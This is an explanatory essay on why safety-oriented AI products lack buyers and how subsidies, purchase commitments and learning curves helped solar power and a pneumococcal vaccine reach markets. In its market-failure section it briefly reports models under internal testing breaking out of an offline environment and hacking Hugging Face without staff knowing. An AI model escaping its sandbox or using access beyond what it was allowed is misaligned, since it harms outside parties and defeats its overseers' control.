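# How markets for safer AI products get started, and which public policies help

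## Why safer AI can lack buyers, and how new markets begin

A safety-oriented AI product is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, tool or service meant to reduce the harm that AI does, or to protect people and extend what they can do. Companies already sell such products, but much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for them, so ordinary demand may be too weak or come too late. Governments have faced the same problem with other goods and have used subsidies, promises to buy and safety rules to speed up market formation, the stage in which a new product gains its first regular buyers, suppliers, prices and quality standards.

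Safer AI products fall into three groups. The first is AI systems that their makers built to be safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use chatbots to answer customers' questions; a safer chatbot declines to give legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking. The second is tools and services that make other AI systems safe or check whether they are, such as an independent test that a bank might buy before launching its own chatbot. The third is AI tools that protect people or extend their abilities, such as a phone app that warns of a likely scam call. This group also includes defensive cybersecurity tools. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed in July 2026 to develop such tools together.

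### Why private demand can fall short

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. Suppose a safer version of an AI system costs $10 more per user, saves each user $6 worth of trouble, and prevents another $20 of harm to other people. Society would gain $16 per user. But a purely self-interested user won't pay $10 to save $6, and a company that makes the safer version anyway will lose money on it.

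The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research for governments, lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, many AI harms fall on people who were never customers, such as real people depicted in sexual images generated without their consent. Companies have even less reason to spend on prevention when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. The report makes no policy recommendations.

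An incident in July 2026 illustrates the argument, with a company as the victim. OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack, and Perrigo reports that they did not know about it for several days. Hugging Face then demanded $100 million worth of computing power and the full record of what the models had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand as of 27 July.

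Liability law is meant to shift such costs back to whoever caused them. It already applies to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain how well it will work. Developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for what a system does, and an outsider can rarely trace a harm to one design choice. Competition further weakens the incentive to be careful, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that firms may even race towards an outcome they fear, reasoning that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they had stayed in the market.

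Another problem for safety research is spillovers, which are knowledge or lower costs that one firm or country pays for and others use for free. A firm that finds a new safety method pays for all the failed attempts along the way, while a rival who reads the published paper pays only to apply it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes research that improves current products from exploratory work. Companies have invested heavily in the first kind, such as refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Trout expects too little exploratory work, such as the search for systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees, which has no such quick return.

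In the extreme case, this knowledge would be a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to stop anyone from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how far that idea applies.

The evidence that commercial motives distort research is suggestive at best. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of papers from corporate AI laboratories dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, and linked companies' priorities to the race to commercialise. But the figure for academic papers was only 6%, and university researchers aren't selling AI products, so the profit motive is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

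Companies can sometimes prevent rivals from copying their safety research by keeping it secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, points out that safety and reliability are selling points with corporate customers, so a laboratory that publishes its methods gives away an advantage. Secrecy restores the private incentive to do the research, which publishing weakens, but it leaves other companies' users without the results.

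Buyers also often cannot tell how safe a product is. The standard account of this problem is George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose half the cars on a lot are sound and worth $10,000, half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and buyers cannot tell which is which. A sensible buyer offers about $7,000. Owners of sound cars who want at least $8,000 refuse to sell, so only lemons remain and the price drops to $4,000. Buyers would have paid more for a sound car if they could have recognised one.

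*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to AI: a business dealing with another firm's AI agent cannot observe whether anyone governs that agent well, so firms earn too little from careful governance. With AI, unlike with used cars, the seller may not know the quality either. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the more reliable versions on standard tests.

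Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the lemons problem in an experiment, reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Over ten rounds, participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to an AI system from a pool of ten. The researchers varied the share of bad systems in the pool and how much participants could learn about each system. With no information, people used AI too little when bad systems were scarce and too much when they were common. Showing an accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems, even though accuracy was only half of what determined quality, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even with full information, people delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating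 everything.

So a partial label can still be worth having, and people may pay for one. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a data-security label, and their average bid was close to the theoretically optimal amount. But that label guaranteed that no leak would occur, which hardly any real certificate can do.

In both experiments, the person choosing was also the one who stood to lose. When the harm would fall on strangers, even a perfect label gives a buyer no selfish reason to pay for safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that audits and certificates work as signals because they are costly to fake, but that disclosure without liability will not be enough where the externality is large and outsiders can see little.

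### The case for leaving it to the market

Preventing lower-impact AI errors often pays for itself. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses reputation, so it has a reason to train the chatbot further or pay the model's developer to do so. Tsoy, whose analysis doesn't cover catastrophes, finds that the developer may still invest too little in safety.

Buyers do not always lack information, either. Trout notes that anyone can look up how often a popular chatbot invents facts, and that reviewers document faults in AI-written code at length. Business customers find complex deployments harder to judge, but AI vendors now promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs, and insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb sell policies for AI failures. Where such cover has both buyers and sellers, Trout thinks it is much harder to claim a significant market failure. Trout works for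 one of the start-ups selling this cover, which is a reason for some caution, but some of the argument runs against the author's interest, such as the point that the policies cover only small and medium accidents. Trout expects the market to fail for rare disasters, because one careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did for American nuclear power.

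Demand for safety therefore depends on who is buying. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), predicts that businesses and governments will be more averse to risk than consumers. That is fairly good news for safety, since industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue. CNAS reports that Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and that OpenAI projects a business share of around 40% by 2030. But the paper also considers AI that a company uses internally, which has no outside customer to demand safety. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, so pressure from OpenAI's customers would not have put a price on that risk.

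Firms can also make AI safer without intending to. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that firms competing to sell better coding assistants may develop more controllable AI in the process. They argue that policymakers should therefore name the exact market failure they want to correct and explain why the market makes it worse. This requirement is reasonable because it would rule out subsidies for work that companies would have done anyway.

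They also warn that governments may pick the wrong technology. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor, which differed widely in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules had come to favour the same designs. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate the world's nuclear power, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis think the same could happen with AI. A limit on the size of models, meant to reduce risk, might block larger models that turn out to be easier to control.

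*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues against steering technology at all, because nobody knows in advance what an invention will be used for. In 1964 Theodore Maiman, who had invented the laser a few years earlier, called it "a solution seeking a problem"; lasers are now used to read bar codes and perform surgery. The essay adds that even officials who knew the best direction would depend on a few large AI companies for technical expertise, and those companies could shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

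Both works accept some public involvement. EIG credits the US government with a pivotal role in the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, and distinguishes funding research from trying to micromanage a technology's direction. Bryan and Teodoridis accept that markets left alone are especially poor at rewarding innovation, and favour regulation that sets goals without dictating methods.

The reactor story is a single case, and it is stronger evidence against endorsing a design than against paying for safety. A government can avoid the 1962 mistake by rewarding any product that achieves a stated result. Someone then has to measure that result, which could be hard for AI, since the warm-sounding models passed their tests while giving worse advice.

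### Push, pull and the first customers

Governments can pay for research or development in advance through grants or tax credits, which is called push funding. Pull funding pays only when a developer delivers or a customer buys, through prizes, purchase promises or subsidies to buyers.

A ministry that wants better software for detecting scam calls could give three laboratories $1 million each today, or promise $3 million to whoever first catches 95% of the scam calls in a test set without blocking genuine ones. If all three laboratories fail, the ministry will have spent $3 million on grants but almost nothing on a prize. However, a laboratory without savings cannot work for years towards a prize, and no laboratory will try unless it trusts the ministry to pay. The prize also works only if the test set resembles real calls.

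Push and pull funding suit different market failures. Grants, a form of push funding, are the usual answer to spillovers because they pay for knowledge that its discoverer could never charge for. Trout calls them essential for exploratory safety research. Pull funding makes more sense for a product that is nearly ready but short of customers. Neither helps buyers judge quality unless the payer publishes its test results, which other buyers can then use as a certificate.

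Private customers often start a market before any subsidy does. A niche market is a small group of buyers who will pay more for an immature product because it meets a special need. A hospital might accept an expensive, limited chatbot if one wrong dose would cost it more than the software. An early adopter buys before price and quality have settled, and may do so out of curiosity or a wish to be ahead rather than a special need. Both kinds of buyers tolerate faults that ordinary customers would not, and the maker learns what to fix from their complaints.

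An anchor buyer is a customer whose orders are large enough to justify suppliers' investment. Governments are the obvious candidates, and CNAS recommends that they use their purchasing to strongly signal demand for safe and secure AI. The risk is that suppliers tailor their products to that one buyer, and a system that suits a defence ministry may be of little use to a school.

### The learning curve

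Early sales may do something else as well, which is to make the product cheaper for everyone who comes later. The learning curve, or experience curve, puts this as a formula:

C(x) = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x₀ is the total number of units that makers have produced so far, C₀ is the current unit cost, C(x) is the unit cost once total output reaches x, and b sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) cites later work in which a version of the curve fitted data on 51 technologies reasonably well. Solar panels are the best-known modern example.

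Suppose a new product costs four times as much as its rival and has a learning rate of 20%. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies its cost by 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The cost has to fall to a quarter of its starting level, which takes about 6.2 doublings, since 0.8^6.2 ≈ 0.25. Makers must therefore reach about 74 times (2^6.2) their starting cumulative output before the new product matches the old one, assuming the rival's price doesn't change.

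Suppose makers have produced 1,000 units so far, and the new product costs $400 against the rival's $100. Its cost would match the rival's once total production reached about 74,000 units. Customers who buy at cost until then would spend roughly $10.3 million in total, about $3 million more than the rival would have cost them. No single customer has much reason to pay that extra $3 million, because the benefit of making the product competitive goes to those who buy later. Niche buyers, early adopters and subsidies can help cover it.

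The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Output has to grow about 15-fold at a learning rate of 30%, but more than 9,000-fold at 10%, in which case a subsidy that looked temporary becomes a permanent expense.

It is also hard to tell whether growing output causes costs to fall. If output grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with output also falls steadily with time, so the data cannot easily separate the effect of output from that of other changes over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that output in its data did mostly grow this way, so the learning curve and a plain time trend gave similar forecasts. The cause hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a great deal to a government that buys a product to bring its cost down. If costs were falling anyway, thanks to scientific progress elsewhere, the extra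 purchases did not reduce them.

The formula describes repeated production. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to the parts of a plant, such as magnet modules, whose costs should fall with repetition, modular units and larger-scale manufacturing. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Ford's Model T followed the curve quite well for a time, but that any such formula is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially.

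It is unclear whether the curve fits software. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the money goes into training, running and testing the model. CNAS reports that the quality-adjusted price of running AI models has fallen steeply, but chips and algorithms improved over the same years, so the drop alone is not enough to establish a learning rate. Testing is more like repeated production, since an auditor's hundredth hospital chatbot probably takes less time to test than the first, at least until a new generation of models makes the old tests obsolete. Safety research is the most doubtful case, because a laboratory makes each discovery only once and nobody has shown that later discoveries cost less.

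## Solar power: subsidised buyers and falling costs

Solar panels are the standard example of a product that became cheap while governments paid people to buy it. The lead passed from the United States to Japan, then Germany, then China, and nobody planned the sequence. Greg Nemet, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who wrote a book about this history, recounts it in Hear This Idea's 2022 podcast interview, *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*. Economists have since tried to work out how much of the fall in cost the subsidies caused, and whether governments could have achieved the same result for less money.

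### From the oil crisis to cheap panels

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, developed the silicon solar cell in the 1950s, partly because it needed power for telephone equipment in remote places. For years, few other customers bought the cells. In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States and other countries that supported Israel in that month's war. President Nixon responded with Project Independence, which was meant to end the country's dependence on foreign energy by the end of the decade.

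Most of the money went to nuclear power and synthetic fuels, and less than 1% went to solar. Even that was an enormous sum for a field with a few dozen researchers. They could use it quickly because they already had a research plan. Specialists joined them from the space programme and the electronics industry. One of these, Paul Maycock, came from the chip maker Texas Instruments and was the first to apply the learning curve to solar panels. After 1981 the Reagan administration cut the solar research budget by 90%.

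Japan had lost its oil supply too, and its research effort, the Sunshine Project, was smaller than the American one but steadier. Japanese electronics companies such as Sharp and Sanyo also found a niche market unrelated to energy policy, putting tiny solar cells into watches, calculators and toys. A 40-cent cell was affordable in a watch, but it produced such a small fraction of a watt that no power company would have paid that price. In the mid-1990s the Japanese government offered households a rebate of half the cost of a rooftop system and phased it out over ten years. About 200,000 households took part.

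Germany borrowed the idea of support that shrinks on a schedule from Japan and the idea of a long-term guarantee from California. California had given wind farms an above-market price for ten years in the 1980s. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 promised owners of solar systems a high fixed price for 20 years, and the German market quadrupled in the first year. According to *Policy competition in clean technology* (2018), Germany had about 40% of the world's installed solar capacity by 2005, against 28% for Japan and 3% for the United States.

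Chinese manufacturers grew by filling German orders. Around 2001 a Chinese researcher returned home from a leading solar laboratory at the University of New South Wales in Australia, raised $5 million and opened a factory in Wuxi that could make ten megawatts of panels a year, enough for a few thousand roofs. A 30-megawatt line followed six months later. Companies like this one bought used equipment from around the world and later raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange. China's central government took little interest until the financial crisis of 2008, when foreign governments began cutting their subsidies. It then made $30–40 billion available to keep the manufacturers in business, and in 2011 it introduced its own feed-in tariff.

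In lecture slides on the same history, Nemet puts the cost of solar electricity at about $7,000 per megawatt-hour in the American phase, $800 in the Japanese, $400 in the German and $18 in the Chinese. (A European household uses a megawatt-hour in three or four months.) Around 2018, unsubsidised solar farms began to win contracts against fossil fuels.

### How a guaranteed price turns into factory orders

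A feed-in tariff is a guaranteed price, fixed for years, for each unit of renewable electricity supplied to the grid. The owner of the solar installation receives the money, not the companies that make the panels. The rate depends on when the installation starts operating.

Suppose a rooftop system costs €20,000 and supplies 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At a market price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn €250 a year and take 80 years to pay for itself. At a tariff of 40 cents, it would earn €2,000 a year, pay for itself in ten years and make a profit for another ten. Because sunlight is free and the law guaranteed the price, lenders saw hardly any risk, and German owners could borrow at around 2%.

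The household then hires an installer, who orders panels. Manufacturers can sell more panels at any given price, which makes improvements in the factory more valuable. An improvement that saves one cent per watt is worth ten times as much to a firm that sells ten times as many watts. A subsidy promised to homeowners can therefore pay for research at a company not mentioned in the law.

The tariff for new systems also falls over time. Existing owners keep their old rate, but manufacturers have to cut their prices to attract next year's customers.

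Solar panel sales respond to feed-in tariffs. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) shows that Japanese sales were low in 2010 and 2011, rose after the government introduced a feed-in tariff following the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and fell when it lowered the tariff in 2015, even though panels were still getting cheaper. In Germany, households rushed to install panels in mid-2012, just before a large tariff cut.

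### Did the subsidies make panels cheaper?

It is much harder to show that subsidies lowered the cost of panels, and a learning curve cannot prove it. Gerarden instead built a model of competing manufacturers, fitted it to their actual behaviour, and used it to simulate what would have happened without subsidies.

The quarterly data run from 2010 to 2015. They cover 15 firms that together had about 70% of the world market for conventional panels and sold in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. The first step was to estimate how sales in each market responded to prices and subsidies. In most estimates, a 1% price cut raised sales by 1.3% to 2.5%.

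The next step was to infer what each firm's panels cost to make, which firms do not publish. Panels are nearly interchangeable, so all firms in a market get about the same price, and in Gerarden's model each firm decides how many to sell while allowing for the fact that extra sales push that price down. A firm with a large market share has more to lose from a lower price. If it keeps selling anyway, its costs must be low. As a formula:

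unit cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ price sensitivity)

If the price is $1 per watt and price sensitivity is 1.5, a firm with 3% of the market must have a cost of about 98 cents per watt, and a firm with 15% must have a cost of 90 cents.

Gerarden measured innovation by efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. Median efficiency in the United States rose from 14.1% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015. A more efficient panel needs less material per watt, and materials made up about two-thirds of the cost. Efficiency also has an advantage over cost as a measure, because manufacturers print it on the specification sheet, whereas a fall in a Chinese firm's costs might only reflect a larger government subsidy.

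In the model, firms weigh the price of raising efficiency against the profits they expect from lower costs later. They made an improvement slightly less than once a year. Each one cost about $109 million by the model's estimate, with a wide margin of error (roughly $56 million to $202 million). This estimate fits reasonably well with what the listed firms reported spending on research and equipment.

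In Gerarden's simulation, removing the subsidies while holding costs fixed cuts the solar capacity that buyers install between 2010 and 2015 by 51%. When firms also innovate less because the market is smaller, installed capacity is 78% lower, and prices fall only about a third as far as they otherwise would.

German subsidies also helped buyers elsewhere. They led firms to innovate more, which made panels cheaper everywhere, and 86% of the extra adoption resulting from that innovation took place outside Germany. That is roughly the share one would expect from any worldwide price cut, since Germany bought only about 13% of the panels these firms sold in the period. The 86% figure shows only how the benefit was divided, and the size of the benefit is less certain.

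The 78% is much less secure than the 51%. Depending on the version of the model, better efficiency explains only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. To get from there to 78%, Gerarden assumes that subsidies sped up all the other cost reductions in the same proportion, and calls the result "somewhat speculative". If only efficiency responds to demand, then counting innovation raises the estimated benefits of the subsidies by just 4%. With the broader assumption the benefits more than double. (Neither version subtracts what the subsidies cost.)

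So the other causes of the price fall matter a great deal. One was the price of silicon, the main raw material. In the versions of Gerarden's model that include it, a 10% drop in the silicon price was associated with a drop of about 6% in the cost of panels. Nemet's slides also show factories growing from almost nothing to hundreds of megawatts a year, wafers becoming larger and thinner, and less output being wasted. The Chinese government's support for manufacturers also lowered prices, but partly by moving the cost from customers to Chinese taxpayers.

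Some of these causes probably depended on subsidised demand too, because firms build giant factories only when they expect customers. Nemet describes how Chinese firms changed something with every new production line, merging two steps or replacing manual work with a machine. He also describes how, as the market grew, equipment makers began designing cheaper tools for solar firms instead of selling them the high-precision ones made for computer chips. Solar demand first helped create a silicon shortage, which stopped panel prices from falling in 2006 and 2007, but the shortage then attracted new silicon plants that brought prices down.

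The true effect is therefore plausibly well above the narrow estimate, but nobody has measured how far above. The 51% figure does not depend on any of this, and it leaves out the decade before 2010, when German buyers gave the first Chinese factories most of their business.

### Thirty-five lost years, or money spent too soon?

Nemet thinks cheap solar power could have come much earlier. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Nemet counts about 35 years in which little happened: 15 between the first commercial cell and the oil crisis, 15 between the American cuts of 1981 and the Japanese programme of the 1990s, and about five after the financial crisis. With steadier support, the world might have avoided half of this delay. Solar power would then have been cheap in the early 2000s, just as China's growth was speeding up.

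This is an expert's judgement, not the result of a model, and parts of it are open to doubt. The price of panels fell by 75% between 2010 and 2015, so the last five years hardly look wasted. Solar manufacturers also inherited pure silicon, production equipment and much know-how from the computer industry. A big solar programme in 1960 would have lacked much of that.

There is also a reasonable argument for waiting. Suppose panels cost $4 per watt today and will cost $1 in ten years whatever any government does. A government that waits gets four times as many panels for its money, and loses only the clean electricity that the smaller number would have generated in those ten years. Gerarden agrees that if subsidised demand had not led firms to innovate, governments might have done better to wait until the innovations had arrived.

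Whether waiting made sense then depends on how far prices would have fallen without subsidies. If Gerarden's broader estimate is right, most of the fall would not have happened without them, at least not by 2015, and if every country had waited, cheap panels would have taken much longer to arrive. Waiting would have had a smaller downside if the narrow estimate is right. Even on the broader estimate, a single country can do well by letting its neighbours subsidise first.

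The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because research costs far less than mass purchasing. The United States spent a couple of billion dollars on solar research in the decade after 1973, while Germany's subsidies cost $220 billion, according to Nemet's slides. Most of the 35 years passed without serious research or small trial markets, and filling those gaps would have been cheap. Stopping and starting also wastes researchers' expertise. After 1981, American solar researchers left for other fields, although enough stayed for the work to continue. One can agree with Nemet about all of this and still suspect that Germany bought too many panels while they were expensive.

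### Grants or guaranteed prices

A more specific flaw in the German scheme was that it paid over 20 years, and people care less about money they will receive years from now than about money they get today. In *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?*, Von Ditfurth and Rausch (2025) estimated how much less. For solar systems below 15 kilowatts that homeowners installed between 2012 and 2021, they compared buyers' reactions to changes in the purchase price and to changes in future income. Their model lets households postpone the purchase, so they don't count waiting for cheaper panels as a lack of concern for the future.

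Homeowners valued each euro of future benefit at only 67 cents, as if they faced an interest rate of almost 9% above inflation when market rates were 2–3%. In a similar study of a Belgian programme, buyers valued it at about 50 cents.

This is expensive for the government. For example, a promise of €100 a year for 20 years costs a government that borrows at 2% about €1,640 in today's money, but it is worth only about €940 to a household that discounts the future at 8.7%. The government could have persuaded the same household with €940 on the day of installation and saved about €700. After allowing for inflation and the gradual wear of panels, von Ditfurth and Rausch find that upfront grants would have bought the same number of systems for €4.8 billion instead of €7.5 billion, a saving of 36%.

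That figure covers small homeowners' systems in the later years of the programme, not German solar subsidies as a whole. A company that finances a solar farm with a bank loan probably values future income more accurately than a homeowner does, so switching to grants would save less there. The calculation also leaves out a weakness of grants. They pay as much for a panel on a shady roof as for one in full sun, whereas a feed-in tariff pays only for electricity that reaches the grid. An obvious compromise would be to pay part of the subsidy upfront and the rest for electricity supplied.

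Paperwork can stop a subsidy from working. About half of German households rent, and a 2017 law allowed landlords to sell solar electricity to their tenants with an extra subsidy, but hardly any did. Von Ditfurth and Rausch estimate that the administrative burden was equivalent to losing 22.5% of a system's benefits, or about €2,240.

### How large should a subsidy be?

Governments often choose a sales target and then use a single forecast of demand to work out the subsidy needed to reach it. Cohen, Lobel and Perakis (2016) show in *The Impact of Demand Uncertainty on Consumer Subsidies for Green Technology Adoption* why the resulting subsidy tends to be too small.

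Suppose a car maker expects to sell 100 electric cars on average, but is equally likely to find 50 buyers or 150. If it builds 100, it will sell either 50 or 100, an average of 75. High demand can't make up for low demand, because the maker can't sell cars it hasn't built. When profit margins are thin, the maker will be even more cautious, since each unsold car costs far more than a sold one earns. The subsidy has to be large enough to make up for both effects.

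Cohen and colleagues applied their model to the Chevy Volt, a plug-in hybrid that General Motors launched in December 2010. It listed for about $40,000, buyers received a federal tax credit of $7,500, and some 35,000 Americans bought one in the first two years. In their simulation, the best subsidy nearly doubles when the government accounts for uncertain demand. MIT News' *Sensible subsidies* adds that early sales are more expensive to secure than later ones, so the subsidy needed to sell 10,000 Volts is much less than five times the subsidy needed to sell 2,000.

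The direction of the error is more believable than its size. The doubling depends on the uncertainty the researchers assumed, not on a measurement of what went wrong with the Volt. They assumed a typical forecasting error larger than the actual sales, and a better forecast would shrink the correction. Their model also leaves out any fall in costs from experience, because it has only one maker and one sales period.

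They also compared subsidising buyers with subsidising the manufacturer. The two give the same result when demand is certain. But when demand is uncertain, subsidising the manufacturer costs the government more overall, because it pays for every car made, including those that nobody buys. Customers find more cars available but pay a higher price.

A feed-in tariff fixes the price paid for solar power but not the quantity bought. The risk is that panel prices fall faster than the government lowers the tariff. More people then sign up than the government expected, and it owes each of them payments for 20 years.

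### Who paid in Germany, and who got the factories

German electricity customers covered the gap between the tariff and the market price through a levy on their bills until 2022, when the federal government took over the cost. The levy was hard on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on electricity. Tenants also paid it, though they had no roof of their own for solar panels.

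Heavy industry was exempt. Nemet thinks the law could not have passed otherwise, since steel and car-parts makers could credibly threaten to move their plants to China or Malaysia. The exemption was unfair, but it kept a powerful opponent from fighting the law. The large electricity companies might have fought it too, but German politicians told Nemet that these companies never expected solar to become important.

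Germany also hoped to build an export industry, and for a while it seemed to be succeeding. In 2005 companies based in Germany made 20% of the world's solar cells and Chinese companies 7%. But between 2010 and 2015 Chinese companies made about two-thirds of all panels.

*Policy competition in clean technology* attributes this to the product. A solar panel has few parts and a standard design, so a newcomer can copy it, and customers have little reason to prefer one brand over another. In a 2011 survey, 57% of developers and installers named cost as their main criterion for choosing panels. When a country enters such a market later, its government does best by helping its companies build large factories and undercut the pioneers. International supply chains make this easier, because a newcomer can begin with a single step of production. China started by assembling panels from imported German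 cells.

The paper warns that the loss can destroy domestic support for the policy. Successful manufacturers defend the subsidy, while struggling ones leave the industry or demand protection. Several demanded protection, and the resulting duties on Chinese panels made solar power more expensive in the countries that imposed them.

Germany's tariff paid the same for electricity from any panel, so buyers chose the cheapest. The resulting competition hurt German manufacturers but also brought prices down. Restricting the tariff to German-made panels might have saved some factories, but it would have cut Chinese start-ups off from their first customers and weakened that competition. The law did well at making solar power cheap for the world but was a poor investment as German industrial policy, which may deter governments that care mainly about their own voters from adopting similar subsidies.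 Gerarden concludes that countries may need to coordinate such subsidies, because the innovation one country's subsidy produces also benefits buyers in others.

### Why it worked for solar

German buyers were paying for solar cells that already worked. Physicists had understood the underlying effect for decades, American research had produced a workable design, and Japanese companies had shown that they could make cells cheaply enough for a calculator. The remaining task was mostly to make the same product at lower cost, and large orders are an effective way to encourage that.

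The small size of solar panels also helped. A first factory cost $5 million, a first customer needed only one roof, and manufacturers could try something different with each new production line. Nemet contrasts this with nuclear power, which offers few chances to experiment because a single demonstration plant costs billions, and warns against applying the solar model to technologies of that kind.

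Solar output was easy to measure because a meter counts kilowatt-hours, and a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever produces it. The grid was also already there to take the electricity. The German government could therefore promise to pay for output without judging the quality of anyone's product. Safety-oriented AI products have no comparable measure of output.

Investors believed the promise because a 20-year contract also bound later governments. People and machines also crossed borders freely. Australian laboratories trained Chinese engineers, and so many Germans moved to Wuxi to set up production lines that a Bavarian restaurant opened there.

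Finally, the industry gained customers in more than one country. When Germany reduced its support, Spain, Italy, Britain and California were expanding theirs, and after the financial crisis China became a large market too. Manufacturers could keep investing despite a change of government in any one of these places.

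## Pneumococcal vaccine: a promise to buy before the factories exist

Solar manufacturers had customers in several countries, but a company that wanted to sell a new vaccine to the world's poorest countries had, in effect, only one customer. Gavi, a partnership of governments, foundations and vaccine makers formed in 2000, pools donors' money and buys vaccines for more than 70 countries through UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Such a large buyer can push prices down almost to the cost of production. Donors' money then buys more vaccine, but companies have little reason to build factories to supply poor countries.

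In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia, was killing more than 700,000 children under five each year. Wyeth had launched a vaccine in 2000, but it took nine years to reach the first country supported by Gavi. To avoid a similar delay with the next generation of vaccines, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment. This is a binding promise, made before a product exists or is produced at scale, to buy or subsidise it if it meets set conditions. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had proposed the idea in 2004.

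### The hold-up problem

Once a company has built a vaccine factory, it can't get its money back by refusing to sell, so the buyer can bargain the price down to a level that doesn't cover the cost of building it. A company that expects this will invest too little or nothing at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a dose is worth $9 to donors, costs $2 to make and requires $4 of spending on the factory beforehand. The dose is worth $3 more than its full cost of $6, so it is worth making. But the company has already spent the $4 by the time it bargains with donors, so the gain left to divide is $7 (the $9 value minus the $2 production cost). If they split it equally, the price is $5.50 and the company loses 50 cents on every dose.

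Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, express this as a formula. With no commitment in place, a company adds capacity until the value of one more dose to the donor falls to

c + κ/β

Here c is the cost of making a dose, κ is the factory cost per dose, and β is the share of the gain the company wins in bargaining. A donor who owned the factory would keep building until the value of another dose fell to c + κ. With the numbers above and an equal split (β = ½), the company treats its $4 factory cost as if it were $8. It therefore builds only for doses worth at least $10, even though any dose worth more than $6 is worth making. As β approaches zero, the company builds nothing.

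Research money is exposed to the same risk. An advance market commitment reduces this risk by locking the donors' money in a fund before the company invests. The fund tops up the price of the first doses, and in return the company agrees to keep selling at a low price after the top-ups end.

### Why a simple subsidy fails

The original plan was to pay a fixed subsidy on every dose until the money ran out. At $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion covers about 429 million doses. A company with no rivals and a factory that makes 200 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in a little over two years. With a factory that makes 50 million, it would need more than eight years, but it would still collect all $1.5 billion and spend far less on construction. If the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the company loses nothing by the delay. Kremer and colleagues prove that in this case the subsidy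 gives a monopolist no extra reason to build.

Only two companies were close to having a suitable vaccine, so the donors could not count on competition to solve the problem by shifting subsidies from a slow company to a faster one. The economists advising them therefore recommended that a company's share of the fund equal its share of the supply target, so that a bigger factory would bring in more money, not just the same money sooner. A company promising 50 million of the 200 million doses could then collect only a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, over about two years. A company promising all 200 million could collect the full $1.5 billion in about the same time.

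Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, simulated a single supplier with and without the cap on its share. The supplier offered 200 million doses a year with the cap and 55 million without it. With three competing suppliers, the cap made no difference. The simulation uses round numbers for illustration, and in some versions the cap reduces supply. If capacity costs $10 a dose instead of $4, a capped company supplies nothing, while an uncapped one supplies 32 million doses.

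### The 2009 terms

Gavi launched the scheme in 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid another $3.50 for each early dose. A company that promised X million doses a year secured X/200 of the fund.

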